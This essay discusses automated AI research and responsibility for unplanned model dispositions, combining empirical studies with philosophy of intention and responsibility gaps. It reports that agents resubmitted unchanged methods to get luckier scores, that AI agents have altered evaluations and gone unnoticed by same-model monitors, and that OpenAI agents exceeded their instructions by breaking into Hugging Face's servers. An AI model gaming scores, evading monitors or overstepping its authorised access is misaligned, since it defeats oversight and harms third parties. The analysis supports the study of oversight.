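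The agent ran 50 experiments, five of which failed, and rejected most of the results because they didn't beat its starting recipe. The researchers kept two of its better models. The default recipe, A, scored 46.4%. The agent's own choice, B, which changed the learning-rate schedule and an optimiser setting and added random noise during training, scored 49.2%. By this measure, both were slightly worse than no training.

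A researcher then asked the agent to review its experiments and find what it was missing. The agent proposed two kinds of change it hadn't tried. One was LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The other was to use only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Two recipes with both changes, C and D, scored 62.8% and 64.8%.

Next, 305 people compared answers from the five models without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred C to the untrained model 66% of the time and preferred D to it 60% of the time. They preferred A 53% of the time and B 52%, too close to half to show any improvement.

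The study concludes that the researcher's question made the difference and that people preferred C even though the score favoured D, but its direct comparisons give much weaker support to both claims. D beat C by 62 votes to 57, with 31 ties. C beat B by 65 to 62, and B beat D by 67 to 58. All three results are within the range of chance, so the raters didn't clearly prefer the later recipes to the one the agent had found alone. The study also reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between the score and people's preferences, but with only four recipes, a random ordering would agree at least that well one time in six.

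Individual answers show the weakness of the score more clearly. Asked for a haiku about autumn, B wrote three lines, while D wrote many verses and kept repeating "Autumn's autumn leaves". All three raters chose B. GPT-4 labeled the training data, so the score measured agreement with another model's labels. People chose the lower-scoring model 60% of the time on prompts that called for the right emotional tone, compared with 29% on prompts for personal advice.

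### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a harder task and much closer supervision. Their agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

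(new result − old result) ÷ (perfect result − old result).

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues calculated the overall score as the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is the nth root of their product. An agent that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks but made no progress on another would score zero overall, so it couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy ones.

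Four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked on each fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until they stopped making progress. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, picked a method, and described it in a short paper that it couldn't change after seeing the outcome. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The target model then trained for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it.

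The agents closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flawed measure of success. For every fault, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had hidden from the agents. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in nearly all the tests by Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

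For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck.

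In the next experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. However, agents given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try, and both groups worked towards benchmarks that people had selected. The experiment suggests that the agents didn't need help to decide what to try, but it didn't test whether they could decide which problems were worth fixing.

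This result may be consistent with the preference study, even though a researcher's question apparently rescued the search there. The researcher supplied no ideas and only made the agent stop and look for gaps. Chen and colleagues had built something similar into their system with the survey and the shared results. When they removed the survey from the work on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this comparison rests on single runs. The agent in the preference study may have needed a pause to look for gaps more than it needed a person, and software can provide that pause.

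Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a laboratory's real work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data closed 65% of the gap on Petri audits covering the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent's solution used only about 2,400 examples, but it targeted the ten faults in the audit, while full alignment training also has to address others.

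Chen and colleagues' agents have no score to improve if nobody has written a benchmark for a fault. Even the benchmarks that exist are proxies for how a model behaves in use. The researchers tested for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and they didn't check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

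Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which can rate far more work than people could review. But their ratings of how much another copy of Claude contributed may be unreliable. A constant bias would distort the 26% more than it would distort the rise, since it would affect February's figure too.

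METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the same period. Its main estimate, as reported by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, is that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from AI. The work that Claude leads probably can't explain a doubling by itself, because adding it to an unchanged amount of human-led work would have increased the total by only about 35%. That comparison is rough, since the amount of work and the speed of improvement are different quantities. Claude's help with projects that people lead probably matters too. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

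Leading work is also different from deciding its purpose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to the report. Anthropic found a similar division in its study of Claude Code, its coding agent. In a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

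The division between what people decide and what software decides is shifting. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a success rate of 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Agents can also work for longer before anyone looks at the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. An agent working that long makes many decisions that a person would once have made.

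### What does it take to intend something?

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention. A woman who decides on Monday to bake a cake for a friend's birthday on Saturday has a *distal* intention, which she forms in advance and has to fit with her other plans. On Saturday, she forms the *proximal* intention to start mixing now, with these eggs and this bowl. This intention guides what she does and lets her notice that the batter is too thick. Her *motor* intentions control the force and angle of each stir, mostly without her awareness.

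In a training run that people manage by hand, they have the distal intention, such as making the next model less flattering. They also have the proximal ones, such as stopping today's run and restarting it with a lower learning rate. Gradient updates do roughly the job of motor intentions, though an update rule doesn't represent a goal as a motor intention does. When software chooses the experiments, the middle level changes hands:

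| Method | Who sets the purpose | What picks the next experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning by hand | Developers | Developers |
| Random search | Developers | Chance, within set ranges |
| Population-based training | Developers | A fixed rule that copies high scorers |
| Autoresearch | Whoever writes the instructions | An agent's own hypothesis |
| Automated alignment researchers | The people who choose the faults and benchmarks | Agents that read one another's results |

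Bratman's theory of planning explains how someone can intend an outcome and leave most of the details to others. On his account, to intend something is to have a plan, and plans are usually partial. A man who plans to spend August in Italy may not yet know where he will stay. His plan still gives him problems to solve, such as how to get there, and rules out conflicting options, such as a meeting in London on 10 August. It also stays in place unless he has a good reason to reconsider, so he doesn't have to keep deciding whether to go.

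A travel agent can book a traveler's hotel and trains without taking over the traveler's plan. Chen and colleagues' AI agents were in much the same position. People had decided to reduce sycophancy, their rules excluded certain methods, and the agents worked out how to proceed. It seems right to say that the researchers intended to make the models less sycophantic and delegated the steps, even though they hadn't thought of the methods that worked.

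Delegation becomes less convincing as the plan gets less specific. If the man asks for a quiet hotel near the station in Bologna, he gets roughly what he intended. If he asks only for "something nice in August" and the travel agent books a fishing trip in Norway, he intended to have a holiday, but the fishing was the travel agent's idea. An instruction to raise one number likewise leaves nearly every feature of the resulting model open, and the AI agent fills them in by habit. For example, 98% of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried against sycophancy had the target model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach already prominent in the literature.

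Delegation can also lose the reasons behind a plan. In one person, the distal intention keeps informing the proximal one. A baker who learns that her friend is allergic to nuts leaves them out, because she knows whom the cake is for. An agent that has only a score can't use the purpose to correct the score. The preference study's measure rewarded the recipe behind the endless haiku, and someone had to read the poem to see that nobody wanted this. Developers can reduce this problem by explaining the purpose in the agent's instructions, as Karpathy explained his preference for simple code.

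### Could the intention be shared, or nobody's?

In the preference study, neither the researcher nor the agent had planned to use LoRA before the researcher asked what was missing. The researcher intended to widen the search, and the agent decided how. One could say that the intention to try LoRA was spread across both of them. This description would fit naturally with the hybrid account, which allows an organisation's attitudes to come partly from its equipment.

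Chen and colleagues' system provides a better example, because each agent's short paper served most of the functions of a plan in Bratman's sense. It settled what the agent would try next, and it left problems to solve, such as how to build the training data. It also ruled out other options, since the monitor had to approve any later change to the code. Each attempt began in a fresh session, so a memory file and the shared results preserved what the agents had learned. No person had decided to try that method that afternoon, so if the proximal intention existed anywhere, it was in the agent and its files.

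That is a good reason to think that some intentions in research no longer belong to any person, but not that people and agents share the larger plan. Shared intention in Bratman's sense requires the participants' plans to fit together, and in Chen and colleagues' study only the agents had to make theirs fit. They had to follow the researchers' rules, while the researchers could delete an agent's plan without consulting it, so the agents were more like temporary contractors than partners.

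A more worrying possibility is that the system's choices carry out nobody's plan, but side effects alone don't establish this. Driving to work wears out a car's tyres, which the driver doesn't intend, but the driver still has a plan. If an agent's search makes models more flattering because high-scoring models happen to flatter, that is unconscious selection, and the people who set up the search may still have a clear purpose that would lead them to correct the flattery.

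A system would have escaped everyone's plans if its choices followed a pattern, and nobody had a purpose that explained the pattern or would lead them to correct it. Suppose a company lets an agent choose its own benchmarks, label answers with an earlier model, and set the threshold for success. The staff read only a weekly summary saying that the agent met its targets. After a year, the company's models give much longer answers. No one on the staff wanted this, and each assumes that somebody else did. The change happened because the earlier model rated long answers higher, so every round of selection favored them. An outsider could predict next year's models better from that bias than from anything the staff want.

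People chose the benchmarks in all of the studies above, so none of them went this far. The preference study went partway, because it used a public data set with GPT-4's labels, and the agent was therefore pursuing a taste that no one involved had set out to satisfy. The researchers then asked 305 people what they preferred and found that their preferences differed from that taste.

### Stopping, noticing and undoing

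Whether the plan is still people's own depends less on how much of the work they do than on whether they could change its course. A laboratory could still be carrying out its staff's plan if Claude led 90% of the research, but might not be if Claude led only 10% and that share included choosing the tests. One can ask who decides when a search ends, who would notice if it drifted from its purpose, and who can reverse a result.

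Whoever sets the stopping rule partly decides what counts as success. Suppose a method's true score is 60, and chance moves each measurement by about 2 points in either direction. An agent that has to reach 63 will do so on about 7% of its attempts without improving the method, so if it can keep trying, it has an even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Their time limit restricted such attempts, and only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault. An agent that could extend its own deadline until it succeeded would be deciding for itself how much evidence is enough.

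Noticing drift requires a measure that the agent isn't trying to improve. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used hidden benchmarks for this and didn't use the Petri audits to select anything. In the work on Opus 4.8, however, the agent was trying to improve its Petri results, so those couldn't serve as an independent check. AI agents have sometimes altered the evaluations meant to judge them, so it also matters that the operating system blocked access to the hidden data. Someone must also review the work, and a person spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,601 short papers would need more than 13 working weeks. Chen and colleagues mostly relied on Claude to check Claude. This is thorough and takes little human time, but a monitor may overlook the same things as an agent built on the same model, and the 39 flagged methods are only those that the monitors caught. In its September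 post, Anthropic includes a measure of how well it oversees its agents and announces plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

Autoresearch can restore any earlier version of the code, but a change becomes harder to undo as later work builds on it. If a developer regrets the fourth of fifteen changes, the agent has tested the eleven later changes only with that one in place, and some of them may not help without it. She can remove the fourth change in a second, but she may have to repeat most of a night's experiments to find out which later ones still help. For a company, the equivalent might be regretting a data set that an agent wrote three models ago.

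People can also keep the authority to reverse a decision after they have stopped exercising it. A manager who approves everything an agent recommends for a year may have a very good agent, or she may no longer be reading the recommendations. Her colleagues could check by occasionally slipping in a result that scores well but plainly defeats the purpose of the project, such as a poetry model that never stops writing, and seeing whether she rejects it.

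## Who answers for a disposition that nobody chose?

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that encourages some people's delusions. Nobody at the company wanted this or gave instructions for it, and an automated search picked the training run. Even a full explanation of what caused the disposition wouldn't settle who has to answer for it. Frost may completely explain why a pipe burst, but the tenant can still ask why the landlord didn't insulate it.

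### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody has to answer. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of a tall office building. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, he misses a meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child. The argument goes roughly like this:

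1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to choose something else.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so its makers and operators can't predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. So they aren't responsible for what it does there.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

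Matthias leaves the fourth step implicit. He accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss and blames no one. He thinks learning machines will make such cases much more common, and that so much harm with no one to blame would violate our sense of justice. He also thinks we can't avoid the problem by giving up the machines, because simpler programs can't do their jobs.

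### A laboratory that could have discarded the run

The second step fits the lift better than it fits a chatbot. The lift keeps learning after the manufacturer sells it, so nobody can test its final behaviour in advance. A laboratory usually freezes a chatbot's weights before release and can test the frozen model for as long as it likes.

The staff still can't predict each answer, but they don't need to. If tests show that the model endorses 3% of the delusions people describe to it, the laboratory can expect about 30,000 bad answers in a million such conversations, even though nobody can say which ones. Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. His objection is fair in the case of one stranded executive, but it is much weaker for a disposition, because a disposition is a statistical fact about behaviour, and the laboratory knew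 it before the release.

The staff also have some control that Matthias's argument overlooks. They can't edit the tendency out of the weights by hand, but they can discard the run, keep a different one, or release nothing.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual doesn't mention the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is the main one for a laboratory, because the laboratory decides whether to release the model.

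His argument does work for some rare faults. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in 100,000, in circumstances nobody had reason to imagine. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the fault 99% of the time. If people have ten million conversations a day with the model, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day, and perhaps nobody is to blame for those cases. But after two weeks of complaints, the laboratory knows about the fault and can withdraw the model, so the second step of his argument no longer holds.

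### Blame for an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but we still blame him because he could have decided not to drive. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) think that people who believe in responsibility gaps often forget this kind of indirect blame. They distinguish *operators*, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from *enablers*, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully self-driving car has no operator, but its engineers may have been negligent. By the same reasoning, if a training run produces a bad disposition while nobody is watching, the person who earlier chose the reward carelessly may be to blame.

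A person can be at fault for harm they didn't directly cause. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that someone who sabotages another person's car may be to blame for the crash. They also argue that people who deliberately arrange for a machine to cause harm can't escape blame, because making the arrangement is itself blameworthy.

They go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do what can't be done, so blame can't be both fitting and impossible.

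This argument works against their own definition, but other definitions avoid the contradiction. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under our theories and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. Such a mismatch can exist because either the theories or the intuitions could be wrong, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect it is the intuitions. People often ask how much they would blame a human who had done the same thing, but a machine without moral understanding may be more like a young child, and we don't think anything is missing when nobody blames a toddler.

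According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, control is missing in these cases. *Moral control* is the ability to notice moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a *control gap* if its control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Such an agent exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable, and we may accept less risk from a machine than from a person. Enablers have a duty to close the gap, for example by improving the machine's safety or by giving people meaningful control over it.

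A chatbot that talks to people in a mental health crisis and can't reliably avoid encouraging their delusions has a control gap, even if it hasn't yet hurt anyone. The idea of a control gap is therefore useful to a laboratory before a release, when there is no harm to blame anyone for, but it is less useful for working out which employees should have acted. The reward team may say that the testers should have caught the problem, and the testers may say that nobody asked them to look for it. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) later called this difficulty in identifying who is to blame an *epistemic responsibility gap*.

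### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI makes too many people responsible, rather than too few. He is concerned with *answerability*, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

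His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite having taken every reasonable precaution. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear what happened and what care he took, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

Kiener applies this to accidents with several causes. Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that use less fuel and grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. They would still have to if more people had contributed. A small contribution may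 make the duty to answer less pressing, but it doesn't remove it.

This suits AI training well, because we can ask people to account for their part in a disposition without first working out how much each of them contributed to it. An engineer who added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings and a manager who approved the release would both be answerable for a model's flattery. The users who gave those ratings also helped to cause it, but they probably wouldn't be answerable, because they had no obligation to guard against it.

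However, someone who believes in responsibility gaps can accept all of this. Matthias worried mainly about blame and liability, and a dozen sincere explanations may leave a family with nobody to blame and no compensation. Da Silva notes that closing a gap in answerability doesn't necessarily close one in accountability. In practice, if 200 employees are answerable and each knows about one small part of the training, the family may also hear 200 honest answers without learning why it happened.

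### Making the organisation answer

The family could instead put its questions to the company. List compares responsibility gaps involving AI with an older problem about organisations. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures, but the courts didn't hold any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap.

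Voting can produce a similar gap. In the release panel described earlier, separate majorities found the model safe and useful, so the laboratory released it even though Ben and Chloe both opposed the release. If the panel had also voted on whether the model was affordable, all three reviewers could have opposed the release that their votes produced. Each could truthfully say that they had voted consistently and against releasing it. Da Silva describes such cases as a standard example of a responsibility gap. If the laboratory is an agent, it can answer for the decision even when none of the reviewers fully can.

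List doesn't think we can call something responsible just because it would be convenient to have someone to blame. Otherwise we could blame a hurricane. He gives three conditions:

- *Moral agency*: it can judge what is right and wrong, and act on those judgements.
- *Knowledge*: it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or at least reasonable access to that information.
- *Control*: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

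A laboratory with a working ethics committee, a test suite and the power to cancel a launch seems to meet all three. Because of the clause about reasonable access, a company can't excuse itself by saying it never ran an obvious test.

List also warns against assuming that makers are always responsible for what they make. Parents strongly shape their children but don't normally answer for what those children do as adults. The comparison is too favourable to laboratories, though, because unlike parents they can train several candidates, release the one that tests best and withdraw it if it turns out badly.

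List proposes that society should allow autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. If a system can't be held responsible itself, a person or company would have to take on full responsibility for it, backed by assets or insurance. He also suggests *strict liability*, under which owners or operators would pay for any harm their system does, even if they weren't at fault, and so couldn't avoid paying by saying "the algorithm did it".

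Strict liability can change what a laboratory does before anything goes wrong. Suppose an extra test would cost $2 million and prevent $3 million of harm on average. If the laboratory pays only when a court finds it careless, and courts regard its existing tests as adequate, it saves $2 million by skipping the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $3 million in damages if it skipped the test, so it runs it. But this works only if victims sue. A model that makes millions of people slightly more sure of their bad ideas may do a lot of harm without giving any of them a reason to sue.

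### People in the right places

Storrs-Fox asks when an organisation made up of people and AI agents can be *culpable*, and not just required to pay. We don't think a dog is culpable for dirtying a carpet, because it doesn't understand right and wrong. A company can understand right and wrong through its members, who can say that it has cut too many corners and hire more inspectors. Adding AI agents needn't remove that understanding, even if the agents have none themselves, because the remaining people may still provide it.

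But that isn't enough to make the company culpable for everything it does. Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for an act only if it could have applied its moral grasp to that act. A mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate role in causing the act. A company might have a thoughtful board and a large ethics department and still not be culpable for a decision that neither could have affected.

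This condition becomes important as models take over choosing training runs. Suppose an agent trains forty candidates overnight, keeps the one with the best score and publishes it automatically. The ethics team sees only a monthly summary. Nobody who could have recognised the problem with the winning model could have stopped its release, so on this view the company may not be culpable for choosing it. If a reviewer had received the test results and been able to block the release, the company might have been culpable for the same choice.

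Putting someone's name on an approval form doesn't necessarily meet the condition. A manager who has to approve 400 runs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, hardly enough to consider what a model might do to its users. But the condition is about what the group could have done. If the manager has plenty of time and has stopped reading the reports, the company had the capacity and failed to use it, so it can still be culpable.

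Worryingly, this implies that a company could reduce its culpability by removing people from its decisions. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a good reply. They argue that the company is indirectly to blame if people chose to set up the process without adequate checks, because that choice involved people with moral understanding. But the choice may be hard to trace if the company removed its human reviewers one at a time over several years, and each removal looked sensible at the time.

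Storrs-Fox argues that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of properly structured mixed groups. He thinks blaming individuals isn't enough, because each person's share of the culpability may be very small.

Storrs-Fox's argument also assumes that AI agents lack a moral grasp. He attributes this view to many recent authors, but it is open to dispute. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't become a moral agent. If one did, it could fill one of the roles that Storrs-Fox reserves for people, and a laboratory might be culpable for a decision that no human had seen.

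### Intending, foreseeing and failing to look

A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. If the drilling turned out to be painless, she wouldn't try to make it hurt. A torturer would. The same test can separate laboratories that release equally flattering models:

| | What the laboratory knew | Why it kept the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | The model flatters people | Flattery brings users back |
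| Foresight | The model flatters people | It writes the best code, in spite of the flattery |
| Neglect | It had reason to suspect flattery and didn't test for it | It had the best overall score |
| Innocent ignorance | It had no reason to suspect flattery | It had the best overall score |

If an update removed a model's flattery and changed nothing else, a laboratory that had foreseen the flattery but not intended it would be pleased, while one that had intended it would try to restore it.

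Unconscious selection excludes intention, since nobody means to change the trait, but it is compatible with everything else in the table. Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess were presumably innocent when their flocks diverged, since each was trying to breed good sheep and had no reason to watch for a difference. A laboratory that now chooses models by user votes can't easily claim it had no reason to watch for flattery, because the GPT-4o episode made the risk well known. It is neglectful if it doesn't check. If it finds that the winning model flatters people and releases it anyway, it foresaw the flattery and accepted it.

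How much looking is enough? The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule in 1947 that lawyers still discuss. It is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the probability of that loss without the precaution. Suppose a test for flattery costs $50,000, and an untested update has a 5% chance of doing $10 million of harm. The expected loss is $500,000. Even if the test would catch the problem only half the time, it would save $250,000 on average, so leaving it out is negligent. The rule is less helpful for a fault that nobody has thought of, because nobody can estimate its probability. It might still require general precautions, such as watching for complaints and keeping the previous model ready.

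Knowingly accepting a harm is not always worse than failing to check for it, though it may seem more callous. A manager who avoids a test because she fears the result may be just as much to blame as one who reads the result and ignores it. If society punished laboratories only for faults they knew about, the safest policy for a company would be to run fewer tests.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic describes a choice between actively shaping Claude's attitudes and letting default training data and generalisation determine them. It doesn't regard the default as automatically truer, safer or more Claude's own, though it thinks leaving a trait alone may sometimes be right. It accepts that inaction is also a choice for which it is responsible. Elsewhere, it cites competition, limited time and immature science as constraints, but takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

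Anthropic clearly accepts responsibility here for traits that it considers and decides not to change. It is less clear whether the statement covers traits that nobody at the company has thought about, since Anthropic can't have decided to leave those alone. It does cover them if "inaction" includes failing to look for them. The statement is an avowal in Pettit's sense and doesn't mention compensating anyone. It will be easiest to judge whether Anthropic acts on it when an unplanned trait does real harm and would be expensive to fix.

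### California's case against OpenAI

A court may soon have to decide what an AI laboratory should have foreseen. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the allegation that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky.

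California's case against OpenAI is about foresight, so nobody needs to show that the company wanted the attack. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the models "were told to hack", but not to break into another company's servers. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He also rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines".

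These allegations don't all claim the same thing. Saying that OpenAI knowingly built dangerous models means accusing it of foreseeing a risk and accepting it. Saying that the attack was foreseeable means only that the company should have seen it coming, which would be true even if it had failed to look. Of the 80 incidents, only those that happened before July and that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, support either claim.

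OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He added that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

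The first part of this answer could help either side. If every major laboratory had already recognised the problem before July, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But if none of them knows how to prevent such behaviour reliably, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. That wouldn't necessarily excuse it, because a whole industry can be careless, and a company can postpone a test it can't make safe. The later improvements are relevant to whether a judge should order further changes, but they aren't evidence of what the company could have known in July.

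The evidence about monitoring reflects worse on OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the hacking lasted for days and that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Even if nobody could have predicted what the agents would do, people at OpenAI could have monitored them as they acted.
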